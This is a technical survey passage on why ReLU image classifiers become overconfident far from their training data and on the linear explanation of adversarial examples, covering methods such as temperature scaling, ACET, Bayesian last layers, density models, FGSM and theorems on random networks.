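The theorem does not apply to every architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's inner values separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation bounds them only for the training data. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence if they are far apart. A network whose logits can never exceed 20 can still give one class 20 and the rest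 0, which gives that class a probability close to 1.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

A standard way to reduce overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) presents it as a method of calibration, which means making a network's confidence match the share of its answers that are correct. This can work well for familiar inputs.

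Dividing the logits by a temperature T makes the confident region start T times as far away, but no finite T removes it. With T = 10, the logit difference in the two-class example rises by 0.05 per unit of distance instead of 0.5. The confidence at distance 10 falls from 99.3% to 62%, but at distance 100 it is 99.3% again. A large T also lowers the confidence on ordinary inputs, where high confidence may have been justified.

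Hein and colleagues add that a reject option also fails. It lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below some threshold, but the classifier is most confident on inputs far from the training data.

### When inputs have a fixed range

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because their pixel values always lie between 0 and 1, and a simple check would catch any input outside that range. The theorem therefore matters most for data whose values have no natural limit, such as some sensor readings.

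Hein and colleagues tested how far they had to scale an input before their networks became overconfident. They took images of uniform random noise and multiplied each one by the smallest factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

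| Network trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

A suitable factor always existed, as the theorem predicts. The result for the clipped images is more surprising because they are valid images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values reach full brightness, so the picture is nearly white, with scattered darker specks. The CIFAR-10 network assigned almost every such picture to one of its classes with high confidence.

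The CIFAR-10 network was also fairly confident on noise that had not been scaled up. Its average confidence was 0.825 on smoothed noise with ordinary pixel values, compared with 0.949 on real test photographs. A network's outputs can drift towards the constant that Kang and colleagues describe and still be much too confident. If this network's outputs had drifted all the way to that constant, its average confidence would have been close to 0.1.

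### Noise experiments and fooling images

Similar results appeared years before the theorem in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tested several classifiers on Gaussian noise. The paper called such inputs "rubbish class" examples because a person would not put them in any of the available categories. It counted any answer with a probability above 0.5 as an error. Most of the tests used maxout networks, which are piecewise linear networks whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

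| Classifier (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Trained on | Error on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate sigmoid per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, no hidden layer | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0% | none |

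The softmax regression in the table is a linear classifier, so overconfidence does not require a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the problem by noting that a linear model gives more extreme predictions far from the data, and that noise with a larger norm produces more confidence. The theorem later made this mechanism exact.

The noise was far from the training data. It had a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, so about two-thirds of the values lay outside the range from 0 to 1. Its typical length was 28, the same as the diagonal of the cube containing all MNIST images. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how networks extrapolate than of how they treat plausible images.

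The errors were also very unevenly distributed across classes. The MNIST network classified 45.3% of its false positives as the digit 5 and none as 8. The CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% of its false positives as "frog" and none as "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". One would expect this if a few classes happened to have the steepest logits in most directions.

At about the same time, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and selects images, to produce what they called fooling images. People cannot recognise these images, but a network confidently assigns them to a chosen class. Finding an image for a chosen class is harder than finding one that the network confidently assigns to any class, and the search took tens of thousands of generations.

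Goodfellow and colleagues found a way to fool networks with much less computation. They started from Gaussian noise and took one gradient step to raise the probability of the desired class. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the elaborate patterns in the evolved images came from the search procedure and were not necessary to fool a network. They acknowledged that ImageNet, with its many classes, might be harder.

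### Radial basis function networks

The radial basis function (RBF) network made no errors on the noise because its units respond to how close an input is to a stored point. Each unit stores a centre c and outputs exp(−γ|x − c|²), which is 1 at the centre and falls rapidly toward zero with distance. If every logit is a weighted sum of these outputs, every logit is close to zero far from all the centres, and softmax gives all the classes nearly the same probability.

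Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough, for a network with one centre at each training input. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, K the number of classes, and A the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is 2.64. Beyond it, every class has a probability between 9% and 11%. Multiplying A by 100 increases the distance only to 3.40, because A appears inside a logarithm.

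RBF networks also fail more gracefully under attack. On MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method, a shallow RBF network in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments was wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. On unaltered test images it averaged 60.6%. (Each class in this network had its own probability, so the confidence could fall below one in ten.)

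Almost nobody uses RBF units for images, however, because they measure distance pixel by pixel, and harmless changes can make that distance large. Suppose an image shows a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel turns off 20 pixels and turns on 20 others, a Euclidean distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Erasing it changes only 20 pixels, a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5. A unit centred on the original stroke therefore responds more strongly to a blank image than to the same stroke one pixel over.

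A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it generalises to many new inputs, including some that it should ignore. An RBF unit responds only to inputs near a particular point, so it ignores most unfamiliar inputs but generalises less well. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both in deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model with enough quadratic damping to resist adversarial attacks had a high error on its training set.

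### Training for low confidence on noise

If the architecture can't be changed, training can at least include inputs that should get low-confidence predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise without losing accuracy on real digits. However, changing a noise sample by one gradient step was still enough to fool the network.

Hein and colleagues turned this idea into two training methods. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and minimises

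average loss on labelled images + λ × average of log(highest class probability) on noise images

The added term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and half were uniform noise. Both kinds were then blurred to give them some of the smooth structure of photographs, and stretched back to full contrast.

For each noise image, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) uses 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to search within a max-norm distance of 0.3 for the variant on which the network is most confident. It then trains the network to be less confident on that variant. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test used 200 steps to search for worst-case noise.

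| Input (Hein and colleagues) | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

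The test error hardly changed: 8.87% for standard training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. CEDA lowered the confidence on noise to the minimum of one in ten, but almost every noise image still had another near it that the network classified with high confidence. ACET removed most of these too. It also lowered the confidence on adversarial examples, although it had not used any in training.

Neither method affected CIFAR-100 or the classrooms. A network trained on noise learns to recognise noise, but other photographs resemble the training images much more than noise does. The pattern was similar for MNIST, where ACET reduced average confidence from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. Valdenegro-Toro gives the general reason that the set of possible outliers is open-ended, so a model trained to recognise some kinds may fail on others.

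The methods offer no guarantee far from the data either, since the trained network is still a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment on networks trained with ACET. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 3 × 10¹⁵ for the MNIST network and 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 8.1 for CIFAR-10 after standard training. For CIFAR-100, the factor did not change. After clipping, at most 3.4% of images had confidence above 95%, except with the SVHN network, where 50.2% did.

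### Bayesian last layers and ensembles

A standard network uses one set of weights, even though many others would fit the training data almost as well. Bayesian methods average the predictions from a range of plausible weights. These predictions are similar near the training data but differ far from it, so the average should be less certain there.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that for two classes it is enough to do this in the last layer. Let φ be the list of values in the last hidden layer, and let the last-layer weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit difference then has mean μ · φ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging over the weights replaces the logit difference, approximately, with

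z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Along a ray, φ grows linearly, so the numerator and denominator of this fraction both eventually grow in proportion to distance, and their ratio approaches a constant.

In the earlier two-class example, the logit difference rose by 0.5 per unit of distance. If its standard deviation also rises by 0.5 per unit, the confidence at distance 10 is 82% instead of 99.3%, and it never exceeds 83%. At distance 1 the confidence barely changes, from 62.2% to 61.7%.

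The decision boundary stays where it was, because z is zero exactly where μ · φ is zero. The method also needs no retraining, since the covariance can come from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. It guarantees only that the confidence stays below some limit less than 1, which may still be high. A wider prior distribution over the weights lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs. The proof covers two classes, and the evidence for more than two is experimental.

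*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) went further by making the uncertainty grow faster than the logits. With finitely many units, the variance grows as the square of the distance from the data, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit difference. Adding the effect of infinitely many extra ReLU units makes the variance grow as the cube of the distance. The ratio z of the logit difference to the standard deviation then falls to zero, and the model becomes maximally uncertain far from the data, while its predictions near the data stay the same.

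Many practitioners instead train an ensemble of networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This works far from the data only if the networks disagree more as they extrapolate further. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* that the networks sometimes disagree less.

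Kurniawan and colleagues studied neural-network interatomic potentials for carbon, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways: resampling the training data, switching off random units, starting from different random weights, and saving snapshots during one training run. They then squeezed and stretched simulated crystals of graphene, graphite and diamond, and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations.

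As the crystals were deformed beyond the range of the training data, the spread of predictions rose at first, though more slowly than the error. Under stronger deformation, the spread levelled off or fell while the error continued to grow. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three crystals, although it took deformations of up to 20% in graphene and graphite. For stretched diamond, the networks predicted nearly the same energy curve, which was flat where the true one rises.

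The cause is unknown. These networks used tanh units, which could make the outputs of all the networks in an ensemble level off together. The units in the last hidden layer had levelled off in strongly compressed graphene, but they had also done so near the normal spacing, well within the training range. The spread also levelled off in some cases in SchNet, which has a different design. The theorem about ReLU classifiers does not cover any of these models, which predict energies instead of classes. Still, the result shows that disagreement within an ensemble is a poor measure of how far an input is from the training data.

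### Density models with guarantees

RBF networks become uncertain far away because they measure distance to the training data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added such a measurement to a ReLU network without replacing it. They fitted two probability densities alongside the classifier, one to the training images (p_in) and one to a broad collection of other images or noise (p_out). The combined model gives class y the probability

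p(y) = (p_net(y) × p_in + (1/M) × λ × p_out) / (p_in + λ × p_out)

where p_net(y) is the network's own softmax probability, M is the number of classes and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs. Where p_in is much larger than p_out, the network's answer passes through almost unchanged. Where p_out is much larger, every class gets about 1/M. The order of the classes never changes, so neither does the predicted class.

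Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and the guarantee requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every training-data Gaussian. A one-dimensional example shows why. Let p_in and p_out be Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviations of 1 and 2, with λ = 1 and two classes. Even if the network is 100% confident everywhere, the combined model's confidence is 53% at x = 3 and 50.01% at x = 5, because the narrower Gaussian falls much faster. Meinke and Hein's theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/M, for any ε.

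They also proved an upper limit on the model's confidence throughout a ball around a given point, which an attacker searching inside that ball cannot exceed. To compare their model with existing methods, they chose balls around noise images such that its confidence was provably below 1.1/M everywhere in each ball. They then searched the same balls for images that other detection methods would accept. Nearly all the other methods failed on at least one dataset.

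Meinke and Hein used a mixture of Gaussians rather than a more powerful density model because the usual image generators can also assign high densities to images unlike their training data. Valdenegro-Toro considers density estimation the best detection method in theory but difficult in practice. A Gaussian mixture describes photographs only crudely, so although it is reliable far from the data, it is much less reliable on unfamiliar photographs.

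### An added "none of these" class

Another approach gives the network an extra output for inputs that belong to none of the real classes, and trains that output on miscellaneous images. The theorem still applies. Far along a ray, the largest logit is the one with the largest slope, and nothing ensures that this is the added one.

Rashid and colleagues tested this with noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000. They set the detection threshold to accept 95% of ordinary test images, then counted how many far-away inputs it also accepted. A standard CIFAR-10 network accepted all of them. A network with an added class accepted an average of 20% over five runs, or 40% for noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The large error bars are consistent with a network that rejected all the far-away inputs in most runs and accepted all of them in one or two.

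Their solution is to make the added logit a weighted sum of the squares of the values in the last hidden layer, with only positive weights. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the values themselves, so they grow at most linearly along a ray, while the added logit can grow quadratically. A quadratic term eventually exceeds any linear term and stays larger. For example, 0.01t² is larger than 0.5t for all t above 50. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues proved that the added class has the largest logit far away in almost every direction, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. In experiments on five datasets, the modified networks accepted none of the far-away inputs.

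On realistic images, squaring the logit made little difference. Across six collections of unfamiliar inputs, the standard CIFAR-10 network accepted an average of 51.1%, compared with 5.7% for the network with an ordinary added class and 6.0% for the one with the squared logit. Nearly all of the improvement over the standard network came from training on 300,000 miscellaneous images.

### Training on samples from between the classes

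Because the choice of training outliers matters so much, recent work has looked for better ones than noise. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) generate pictures that lie between the training images. They first compress every training image into a code of 256 numbers. They then use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to divide the space of codes into cells of equal probability, one for each image.

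A tiny step across the border between two cells abruptly changes the assigned image. The change is most drastic where the two codes point in very different directions, so Tang and colleagues keep the 10% of borders with the largest angles between codes. They blend the two codes at each of these borders and decode the mixture into a picture, which typically has features of more than one class. These pictures make up half of each training batch, and their target is equal probability for every class. Blending images without using the borders as a guide worked less well.

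Tang and colleagues also retrained several earlier methods on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. All figures except the test error are average confidence, which cannot be lower than 10%.

| Method (Tang and colleagues) | Test error | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.79% | 84.22% | 85.98% | 87.45% | 98.90% |
| ACET | 6.87% | 82.16% | 82.36% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
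| Density model, noise as outliers | 5.86% | 72.48% | 75.95% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Density model, photographs as outliers | 5.55% | 76.52% | 81.49% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Optimal-transport samples | 7.52% | 13.18% | 64.79% | 10.00% | 26.42% |

The new samples greatly reduced confidence on house numbers (SVHN) and helped somewhat with CIFAR-100, whose pictures are the most similar to the training data. ACET and the density models did better on worst-case noise, which they target. ACET's 82.16% on SVHN is far above the 26.3% that Hein and colleagues reported with a different network and training set-up, so its benefit for house numbers may have been partly luck.

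The optimal-transport method has no guarantee far from the data, since it doesn't change the ReLU architecture. It also raised the test error by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.7 on CIFAR-100, although Tang and colleagues describe the accuracy on familiar images as unharmed.

The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images, the standard network also accepted 66.8% of the pictures in OpenImage-O, a collection of unfamiliar photographs, while the network trained on the new samples accepted 64.0%. The network trained on the new samples also had a higher test error, 26.4% compared with 23.9% for the standard network.

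Valdenegro-Toro describes detecting out-of-distribution inputs as an unsolved problem and illustrates the difficulty with a much easier task. He trained a network on MNIST digits, averaged its predictions over many random choices of switched-off units, and tested it on pictures of clothing. The uncertainty generally separated digits from clothing well, but the network gave very confident predictions for some shirts and shoes, and was less certain about some badly written digits than about most of the clothing.

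## The linear explanation of adversarial examples

The near-linearity that makes networks overconfident far from their training data may also explain why they make errors so close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014, and it soon became the standard one. How well it holds up depends on how closely a classifier's weights align with the images it classifies, which the original argument left out.

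### The pockets hypothesis

The linear explanation replaced an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues about how a network could classify nearly all test images correctly and still misclassify an image very close to each of them. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, which random sampling almost never hits. The pockets would also be dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so one would lie beside virtually every image.

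*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a toy classifier with this property. It labels a number "plus" if the number is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "minus" otherwise. A number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, and the classifier gets the sign of every irrational number right. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to each of these, and it gets the sign of every nonzero rational number wrong.

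The toy classifier shows that high accuracy and ever-present errors are compatible, but it does not explain why training would produce such a rule. The usual explanation was that deep networks are extremely non-linear. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could amplify a change in its input. These limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of almost 800,000 for the whole network. They pointed out that a large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

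Two of their own findings are hard to explain with pockets. Linear classifiers failed at about the same distortion as deeper networks, although a linear classifier has one flat boundary between any two classes and so cannot have pockets. Networks trained on separate halves of the data also shared some of their errors, which would be surprising if the errors lay in tiny, precisely located pockets.

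### The dot-product argument

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear classifier, whose score is the dot product w · x, the sum of each input coordinate times its weight. Their first premise is that a sensible classifier should give the same answer for x and x + η when no coordinate of η is larger in magnitude than some ε below the precision of the input. Digital images, for example, usually store 8 bits per value, so they lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the range.

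The second premise is linearity, which means that the change adds its own term to the score:

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

An attacker who may move each coordinate by at most ε makes the last term as large as possible by moving every coordinate the full distance, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. In symbols, η = ε sign(w). Each coordinate then contributes ε times the size of its weight. If there are n coordinates and the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by

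ε × m × n

The max norm of the change stays at ε as the number of coordinates n increases, but the shift grows with n. Many individually negligible changes therefore add up to a large shift.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m and the signs of the changes are random, the sum is typically only about ε × m × √n in size. The table uses ε = 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network.

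| Input | n | Shift with chosen signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5.5 m | 0.2 m |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 21.5 m | 0.4 m |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,054 m | 2.7 m |

Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The classifier responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are far stronger.

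### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector. But if its loss J is nearly linear around an image x, the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input can take the place of w:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g · η

The same reasoning then gives the most damaging change within the max-norm limit:

η = ε sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. It needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for every image.

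For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM is exact, so no other change within the limit increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

For deep networks, the method also tests the theory. A single straight step of preset length should usually find an error if the network is nearly linear, but usually miss if the errors lie in small pockets.

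| Classifier (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes to the MNIST digits are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this step size by noting that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits easily. On ImageNet, a step of 0.007 was invisible but still changed GoogLeNet's classification of the photograph they show.

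"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses the same attack to test two rival explanations. The first is that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual networks, which would average out over many networks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. The second is that networks are vulnerable because they haven't learned what real images look like. A generative model, which does learn this, had an error rate of 0.88% on ordinary digits but 97.5% on the altered ones. The paper acknowledges that some other generative model might do better.

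### Broad error regions and shared mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a 4 forward and backward along the FGSM direction, past the point where the classification changes, and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits were clearly piecewise linear. The network classified the image as a 4 only in a narrow range around the original, and beyond that the wrong answers were stable over long stretches. The plot covers only one image, but it is what we would expect if the attack crosses a flat boundary into a broad region of error. Almost any long enough step with a component along the gradient would then cross the boundary too.

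Broad regions help explain why one network's adversarial examples fool another, but not why the two networks often agree on the same wrong class. To explain this agreement, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all networks trained by current methods resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so it would also make similar errors.

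They tested this by running two shallow classifiers, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, on adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network. The softmax classifier assigned the same class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap arose because the two classifiers have different error rates. On images that the maxout network and the shallow classifier both got wrong, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

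The gap of thirty points supports the hypothesis, but even the lower figure is well above the 11% or so expected if two unrelated classifiers chose among nine wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time and inferred that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The agreement may also arise because some digits look alike, so that any classifier that misclassifies a 4 tends to label it a 9.

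Earlier transfer results from Szegedy and colleagues also limit the claim. Their adversarial examples for a weakly penalised linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units only 2% of the time. Examples for a linear classifier with a stronger penalty, which needed more distortion, fooled that network 35.9% of the time. Deep networks evidently behave partly like linear classifiers, and Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour causes a significant share of the shared errors.

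### Objections from linear classifiers

Tanay and Griffin criticised the argument as it applies to linear classifiers, where it should be strongest. Their first objection is that it ignores growth in the original score w · x. If the weights and pixels keep their typical values as n increases, the shift w · η grows in proportion to n, but w · x can too. The ratio between the two then stays the same, so a high-dimensional problem is no more vulnerable than a low-dimensional one.

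They checked this by enlarging the MNIST digits. They trained one linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as it can from both classes, to separate 3s from 7s at the original 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. They added slight noise to every pixel in both versions. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified required a Euclidean change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was similar, at 0.164 and 0.155. The altered digits looked much the same at both sizes, although the larger images had more than fifty times as many dimensions.

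Their second objection uses two artificial classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. All the images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in class I and white in class J. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. The shortest path from a class I image to the boundary turns the right half grey, and going further turns it white. A person would agree with the classifier's new answer, so the changed image belongs to the other class and is not an adversarial example. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

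Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the failures of linear classifiers on MNIST are the same phenomenon as the failures of deep networks on ImageNet. The change that makes a linear classifier label a 3 as a 7 is easy to see and resembles the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, whereas the change that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like fine-grained noise. They instead attribute adversarial examples to the boundary tilting until it runs close to the data.

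### Alignment between weights and inputs

A little geometry shows where the two sides part. Let θ be the angle between the weight vector w and the image x, and suppose that the boundary passes through the origin. The score is w · x = |w| |x| cos θ. Dividing by |w| gives the Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary:

margin = |x| × |cos θ|

The smallest change that alters the answer, as a fraction of the image's length, is |cos θ|. The size of the weights doesn't affect this fraction, and the number of dimensions affects it only through the angle θ.

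If an image has n = 150,528 values, each 0.5 above or below mid-grey, and all the weights have size m, the score w · x depends on how the signs of the weights match the image. If the signs are unrelated to the image, the terms of w · x mostly cancel and the score is typically about 0.5 × m × √n = 194 m. The FGSM shift of 1,054 m is about five times as large and easily reverses the answer. If every weight instead has the same sign as its pixel, the score is 0.5 × m × n = 75,264 m, and the same shift changes it by 1.4%.

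Goodfellow and colleagues compared the shift with a score that does not grow with n, which is reasonable if the weights are not aligned with the images. For aligned weights, it is reasonable to let the score grow in proportion to n, as Tanay and Griffin did. In their artificial problem, with pixel values measured from mid-grey, the cosine of the angle between the weights and a typical image is about 0.87, close to the maximum of 1. Their enlarged digits give the same result as the originals because stretching an image and its weight pattern together does not change the angle between them.

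The formula also helps to interpret an experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained small MNIST networks with various strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights, to make the networks less linear, and then attacked them with FGSM. Stronger weight decay clearly lowered the networks' confidence, but the accuracy curves kept crossing, so no strength was consistently the most accurate. Smaller weights make a function flatter without making it less linear. Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor lowers its confidence but doesn't move the boundary, so the result is weak evidence either way about linearity and accuracy.

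### Theorems about random networks

For two random directions in n dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n. For an image x, a linear classifier with random weights therefore has a margin of about |x|/√n, or roughly 0.26% of the image's length when n = 150,528. This margin equals the root-mean-square value of the image's coordinates. If those values are around 0.5, the margin stays of order 0.5 as resolution increases, while the image's length grows.

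Training starts from random weights, which are not aligned with any image. A series of theorems extends the calculation from linear classifiers to whole networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that, for any fixed input x of dimension d, following the gradient for a distance of about |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output with high probability. Few units switch on or off within that distance, so the gradient never becomes small on the way.

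The theorem covers any distribution of inputs, including ones that some other classifier could handle robustly, so the vulnerability comes from the network. Daniely and Schacham emphasise this because earlier theorems had derived adversarial examples from how the data are spread through the space, which would make every classifier vulnerable.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough for networks with a single hidden layer, unless the layer is exponentially wide. The argument for smooth activation functions compares three sizes. With the input scaled to length √d, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

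- the output is at most about 1,
- the gradient has a length of about 1,
- the gradient changes by at most about R/√d over a distance R.

A step of length about 1 can therefore cancel the output. For d = 150,528, the gradient changes by only about 0.3% over such a step, so the function is nearly linear along the whole step. The function may be complicated at distances comparable to √d ≈ 388, but the attack never moves the input that far. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis.

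The experiments also covered random ReLU networks, with 100 networks for each design and 100 inputs for each network. In networks with one hidden layer, a step along the gradient reversed the sign of the output in every case when the input dimension and the width were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

Later theorems removed most of the restrictions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also found that the result fails if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, because a random network then computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural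 networks with general activations*, dropped the limit on width and allowed a broad class of activation functions. Their proof requires near-linearity only along the gradient direction, whereas the earlier proofs required it in a whole neighbourhood of the input.

These results put an upper limit on the margin. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a matching lower limit for infinitely wide random networks. Up to logarithmic factors, the margin is very unlikely to be much smaller than |x|/√n. But one can usually move a constant fraction of |x| in a direction fixed in advance without crossing a boundary. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast between chosen and random changes in trained networks.

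Adversarial examples may not require linearity. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, derived a bound of the same form from symmetry. A random first layer treats all rotations of an input alike, so the output is positive for a sizeable share of the rotated copies and negative for another. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to some member of any sizeable set of rotations, so a very slight rotation is usually enough to change the sign. For fully connected networks, this gives the familiar |x|/√d. For convolutional networks, however, d is only the number of values at each position, which is three for a colour image, so we can learn little from the bound about ordinary photographs.

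Daniely's proof does not show how to find the adversarial example. Together, the theorems show that the lack of alignment puts the boundary close to the input, and near-linearity lets an attacker reach it by following the gradient.

### Alignment in trained networks

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) points out that a trained network is no longer random, so properties of random networks need not carry over. Training has to create some alignment for the network to classify anything, but how much it creates is an open question.

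Measurements suggest that training changes the distance to adversarial examples surprisingly little. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after scaling every image to a length of 28, which makes |x|/√n equal to 1. For most of the 1,000 test images, an adversarial example lay only a few units away. De Palma and colleagues compared margins before and after training. On MNIST the margins were very close, but on CIFAR-10 training reduced them by a factor of about three, making the trained networks more vulnerable than random ones.

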